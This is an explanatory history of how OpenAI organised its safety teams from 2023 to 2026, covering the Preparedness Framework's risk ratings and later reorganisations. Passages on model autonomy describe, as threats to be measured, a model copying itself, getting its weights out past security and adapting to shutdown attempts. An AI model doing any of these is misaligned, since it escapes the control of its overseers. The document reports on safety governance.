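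According to OpenAI's advertisement, Safety Systems was responsible for the safe deployment of the company's most advanced models and of "future AGI". This work has to begin before release, because OpenAI must first teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. Outsiders sometimes described the team's task too narrowly. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, a news item on the framework, described its focus as reducing risks after a model's deployment.

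### Preparedness

Aleksander Madry, an academic, led the new Preparedness team. He was still hiring when he gave a talk in December 2023, in which he named two of his staff, Todor and Kevin, by their first names. A third early member was Tejal.

Todor was very probably Todor Markov, lead author on the moderation classifier paper. If so, at least one early member of Preparedness had come from product safety, where he had built tools to find misuse by customers. Goldman includes Markov among the long-term safety staff who left OpenAI in 2024.

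OpenAI gave the team four risk areas to begin with:

- persuasion tailored to individuals
- cybersecurity
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats
- autonomous replication and adaptation, meaning a model's ability to copy itself and cope with new conditions

By December the company had renamed the last area "model autonomy" and expanded it to include a model's ability to do AI research. Madry's team also looked for "unknown unknowns", dangers nobody had yet thought to list.

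OpenAI ran a public competition to help identify risks and recruit staff. It offered $25,000 in API credits for each of up to ten good ideas about how someone could misuse its models catastrophically, and received hundreds of entries in half a dozen languages. The winners included proposals about setting off a financial crisis, causing plane crashes by interfering with radio signals, and tampering with a patient's medicine. About 70% of entrants emphasized persuasion, which was already on OpenAI's list. The competition turned up new scenarios but also largely confirmed the company's existing concerns.

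Preparedness had a more formal procedure than the people who tested GPT-4. Under the framework that OpenAI published on 18 December, it was to work as follows:

1. The team rates a model's risk in each of the four areas as low, medium, high or critical. It tests versions without safeguards, including some that OpenAI has further trained for the misuse in question, to see the worst the model can do.
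2. OpenAI adds safeguards, and the team tests the model again.
3. The team reports to a Safety Advisory Group, which has members from the product and research sides of the company as well as from the three safety teams.
4. The group makes a recommendation and the chief executive decides. The board of directors can overrule him, according to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023).

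A model's overall rating is its highest rating in any area. Suppose a model, with its safeguards in place, rates high on CBRN threats and medium on everything else. Its overall rating is high, so OpenAI may continue developing it but can't release it until better safeguards bring the CBRN rating down to medium. If the rating were critical even with safeguards, OpenAI would also have to stop developing the model.

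This procedure would fix two weaknesses of the GPT-4 tests. The Alignment Research Center had not been able to fine-tune GPT-4 to see whether it could be made better at copying itself, whereas Preparedness was to test models fine-tuned for the purpose. The Deployment Safety Board had reviewed only deployments, but Preparedness was also to test models during training, whenever the effective computing power used to train them had more than doubled or researchers had made a major algorithmic breakthrough.

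The team still couldn't stop a release by itself. It supplied the measurements, and people with other responsibilities decided what to do about them. An audience member at Madry's talk objected that an advisory group of only OpenAI staff would have a selection bias. Madry agreed that groupthink was a danger, but said OpenAI also took outside advice and was trying to build a community of independent testers and auditors, a field he called nascent.

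### Where the older groups went

The table shows where the older groups and their work went in the new arrangement. "Documented" means that OpenAI or one of the people involved described the link, and "probable" means that the evidence suggests the link but does not establish it.

| Older group or work | Where it went in 2023 | Strength of the link | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable alignment | Superalignment | Documented | OpenAI's announcement and Leike's tweet |
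| Practical alignment | Safety Systems | Documented for the work, unknown for most of the staff | OpenAI's job advertisement |
| Applied Safety | Safety Systems | Documented for the work, probable for the staff | The same advertisement |
| Trust and Safety | Mainly Safety Systems | Probable | The engineer's duties, and press reports |
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | Preparedness | Probable | Overlap with the subjects of the GPT-4 tests |
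| Policy Research | Stayed outside the three teams | Documented | The framework's list of teams |
| Security | Stayed outside the three teams | Documented | The same list |
| Arranging outside audits | Shared by Preparedness and the Trustworthy AI team | Documented for the task, unknown for the origin of Trustworthy AI | The framework |
| Reinforcement learning and Human Data | Unknown | Unknown | None |

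Of the seven teams on Jacob Hilton's 2022 list, three (Alignment, Applied Safety, and Trust and Safety) clearly or probably fed into the new teams. Policy Research and Security continued separately. No record shows what happened to the reinforcement learning and Human Data teams, although someone must have kept collecting the comparisons that RLHF needs.

Preparedness drew on several sources rather than growing out of one group on this list. Its subjects came largely from the GPT-4 tests, some of its methods came from Policy Research, and its leader came from a university. The diagram of three teams was also a simplification, because the framework gives six teams a role in handling catastrophic risk: the three in the diagram, plus Security, Policy Research and Trustworthy AI. Policy Research was to supply evidence for the risk ratings and help recommend safeguards, so it kept the advisory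 role it had held since GPT-2.

### The report that trust and safety had been replaced

By the day the framework came out, The Information had published a different account of the three teams. In *OpenAI Overhauls Content Moderation Efforts as Elections Loom*, Erin Woo and Stephanie Palazzolo reported that OpenAI had changed how it kept disinformation and offensive content out of its products. They wrote that in the weeks since Altman's return as chief executive, the company "appears to have quietly abandoned" its months-long search for a new head of trust and safety.

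Others repeated the story with less caution. The short item *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* reported that OpenAI had abandoned the search and was replacing the whole division with Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness. According to a reposted summary under the name of Woo (2023), in *After Dave Willner's July exit from OpenAI*, OpenAI had broken up the team, and some developers had called its vetting process slow.

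This doesn't explain where the three teams came from. OpenAI announced Superalignment on 5 July, before Willner announced that he was leaving, and explicitly left misuse and disinformation to others. Safety Systems had a head in August, while OpenAI was still looking for Willner's successor. Preparedness overlapped with trust and safety because it watched for misuse, but OpenAI set it up to study catastrophic risks and did not mention the older team in its announcement.

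A narrower version of the story is much more plausible, in which OpenAI gave up looking for a successor to Willner and distributed what remained of his team. Most of the work probably went to Weng, whose team advertised for an engineer to build out its "trust and safety capabilities". In July the company had wanted a technically skilled person to lead trust and safety, and by December it may have decided that Weng was that person.

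The complaint about slow vetting is harder to explain, because developers had not needed approval for their applications since November 2022, more than a year before the report. They may have been remembering the old review, or OpenAI may have had a later check that it did not publicize.

### Sorting by time or by who does the harm

In its December diagram, OpenAI sorted the teams by time horizon, while Madry sorted them by the source of harm: people exploiting OpenAI's systems, people using AI to do harm, or AI itself. We can compare the two schemes using three examples: a jailbreak, help with making a pathogen, and a model that copies itself.

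| Example | By time horizon | By who does the harm | In the December 2023 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user jailbreaks ChatGPT | Safety Systems | Safety Systems | No category of its own |
| A model helps someone make a pathogen | Preparedness before release, Safety Systems after | Preparedness or Safety Systems | Preparedness, under CBRN threats |
| A model copies itself to another server | Preparedness, or Superalignment if the model is superintelligent | Superalignment | Preparedness, under model autonomy |

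The jailbreak is easy to assign because ChatGPT is a current product and the user is exploiting it, so both schemes lead to Safety Systems. Preparedness also has an interest, because a safeguard that anyone can get around does little to lower a model's risk. In one of the framework's own scenarios, as The Decoder summarizes it, someone discovers an effective new prompting technique. Preparedness then forecasts a critical cybersecurity risk within six months, and OpenAI begins work on safeguards before the risk arrives.

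In the pathogen case, dividing the work by time horizon moves responsibility from one team to another on release day, even though the danger hasn't changed. Preparedness is responsible while the model is in training, because it counts as a frontier model, and Safety Systems takes over once customers are using it, because it is then a current model. This division therefore requires a careful handover when the company is busiest.

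Madry's scheme has another problem, because somebody who asks ChatGPT how to grow a dangerous virus is both exploiting OpenAI's system and doing harm with AI. His distinction makes more sense for a stolen model. In its October announcement, OpenAI asked what criminals could do with a frontier model's weights if they stole them. Safety Systems could not filter a stolen model's answers or ban the thief's account, so the only useful preparation would be to know beforehand how dangerous the model was and guard it accordingly.

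The framework avoids the difficulty by rating models on how much they help, and whom. A model rates low on CBRN threats if it is about as useful as textbooks and search engines, and medium if it gives experts meaningfully better help with making a known threat. It rates high if someone with basic training, such as an introductory university course in biology, could make one with its help, and critical if anybody could. GPT-4 was near the bottom of this scale. It saved its testers hours compared with using a search engine, which suggests medium, but its answers were often vague or wrong, which suggests low.

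The self-copying model fits Madry's scheme worst. He assigned harm done by an AI itself to Superalignment, and an AI that spreads by itself is the clearest example of such harm. Yet OpenAI had given self-replication to his own team, Preparedness, in October. The framework rates a model as critical if it can profitably survive and copy itself with minimal human instruction, or if it can get its own weights out past existing security. Although the framework mentions large-scale misuse by people as one danger of autonomous models, its reason for the critical rating is that such a model would be very hard to control and might adapt to people's attempts to shut it down. That danger comes from the AI itself, so the remit of Preparedness was wider than Madry's scheme implies.

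Sorting the teams by the kind of work they did seems to fit better than either scheme. Preparedness measured and forecast dangers, Safety Systems built protections for models that people would use, and Superalignment looked for methods that did not yet exist. All three could then work on the same threat, such as a pathogen or an escaping model, without competing for it. OpenAI never described the division this way, but the framework comes close, since it assigns the measuring to Preparedness and has that team ask the others to recommend safeguards.

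There is still a good argument for dividing the work by when problems are expected to arise. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the framework, points out that a solution to an earlier problem will probably fail on a later one. Human raters can teach today's model to refuse a request for poison gas, but that method stops working when the raters can no longer understand a model's answers. A separate team can keep working on the later problem despite the constant demands of the earlier one.

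Separating the teams can also cause problems, because the research feeds into products. Goldman notes that some of the most effective ways of controlling today's language models came from people working on the safety of future AGI. RLHF is one example. Staff may miss chances to test their ideas on the current product if they never see it, and those who work only on that product may not have time for new ideas. The written remits suggest that OpenAI did not intend strict boundaries, since Preparedness was to assess everything from the next models to those with "AGI-level capabilities", and Safety Systems' remit also included future AGI.

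### What became of the three teams

The division into three teams lasted about five months after OpenAI published the diagram. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved Superalignment and moved its remaining members into the company's wider research (Fortune, 2024). The team was ten months into its four-year project. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that it had never received anything close to the computing power OpenAI had promised.

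OpenAI said the change was meant to keep these researchers from being cut off from everyone else. Holmes, a reporter at The Information, thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority, partly because it seemed to put more power directly under Altman. Leike wrote as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

More people followed, and Daniel Kokotajlo told Goldman that only about 16 of the roughly 30 staff who had worked on AGI safety remained by August 2024. Hilton had also counted 30 alignment researchers in 2022, but he included people working on current products, so the two figures cover different groups. Kokotajlo had left the company when he made his count, though he still had friends there. Some of those who stayed were able to continue similar projects in other teams.

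In July 2024, seven months after the framework came out, OpenAI reassigned Madry and put Weng in charge of Preparedness as well as Safety Systems. Rafieyan described this as part of a broader effort to bring safety research together under Weng. The third team, Superalignment, no longer existed by then.

Weng later left the company. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, another executive who had overseen Preparedness, moved to recruiting in 2025. That December, OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness at a salary of $550,000 plus equity. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reported that the job would be inside Safety Systems. Dylan Scandinaro came from Anthropic to fill it in February 2026.

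In court in May 2026, Zico Kolter listed OpenAI's safety groups as Safety Systems, Preparedness, an alignment team, a team that wrote the rules for model behavior, and others that carried out investigations. The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* reports that when he was asked about the end of Superalignment, he said other teams were doing some of its research. His list looks more like Hilton's 2022 list than the 2023 diagram.

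In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under research. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Heidecke left, and Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems. Chen argued that safety work should be involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models and launches. Critics quoted by The Next Web replied that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product. Both points can be true, since safety staff who work with a model from the start can prevent more problems, but their manager also has a stake in finishing it.

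A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Engadget (*OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, 2026). The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Engadget corrected its story and understood that the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team. He stayed at OpenAI to study AI systems that improve themselves, according to TNW.

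OpenAI and the Financial Times may have been describing the same arrangement, in which three specialists report to Jain and nobody is head of preparedness. OpenAI could call the specialists a team, while the Financial Times could say that the team no longer exists. TNW's original article raised the concern that no single team now had the whole picture. According to OpenAI, Jain has it, but she also runs the rest of Safety Systems, whereas Madry's only job had been to put that picture together.

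In September 2026, Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported the latest change in the teams' oversight, which was that Paul Christiano was joining the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety and security committee, chaired by Kolter. Christiano led OpenAI's language model alignment team before Leike did. He now has a say over the company's safety practices but does not manage any of its researchers.
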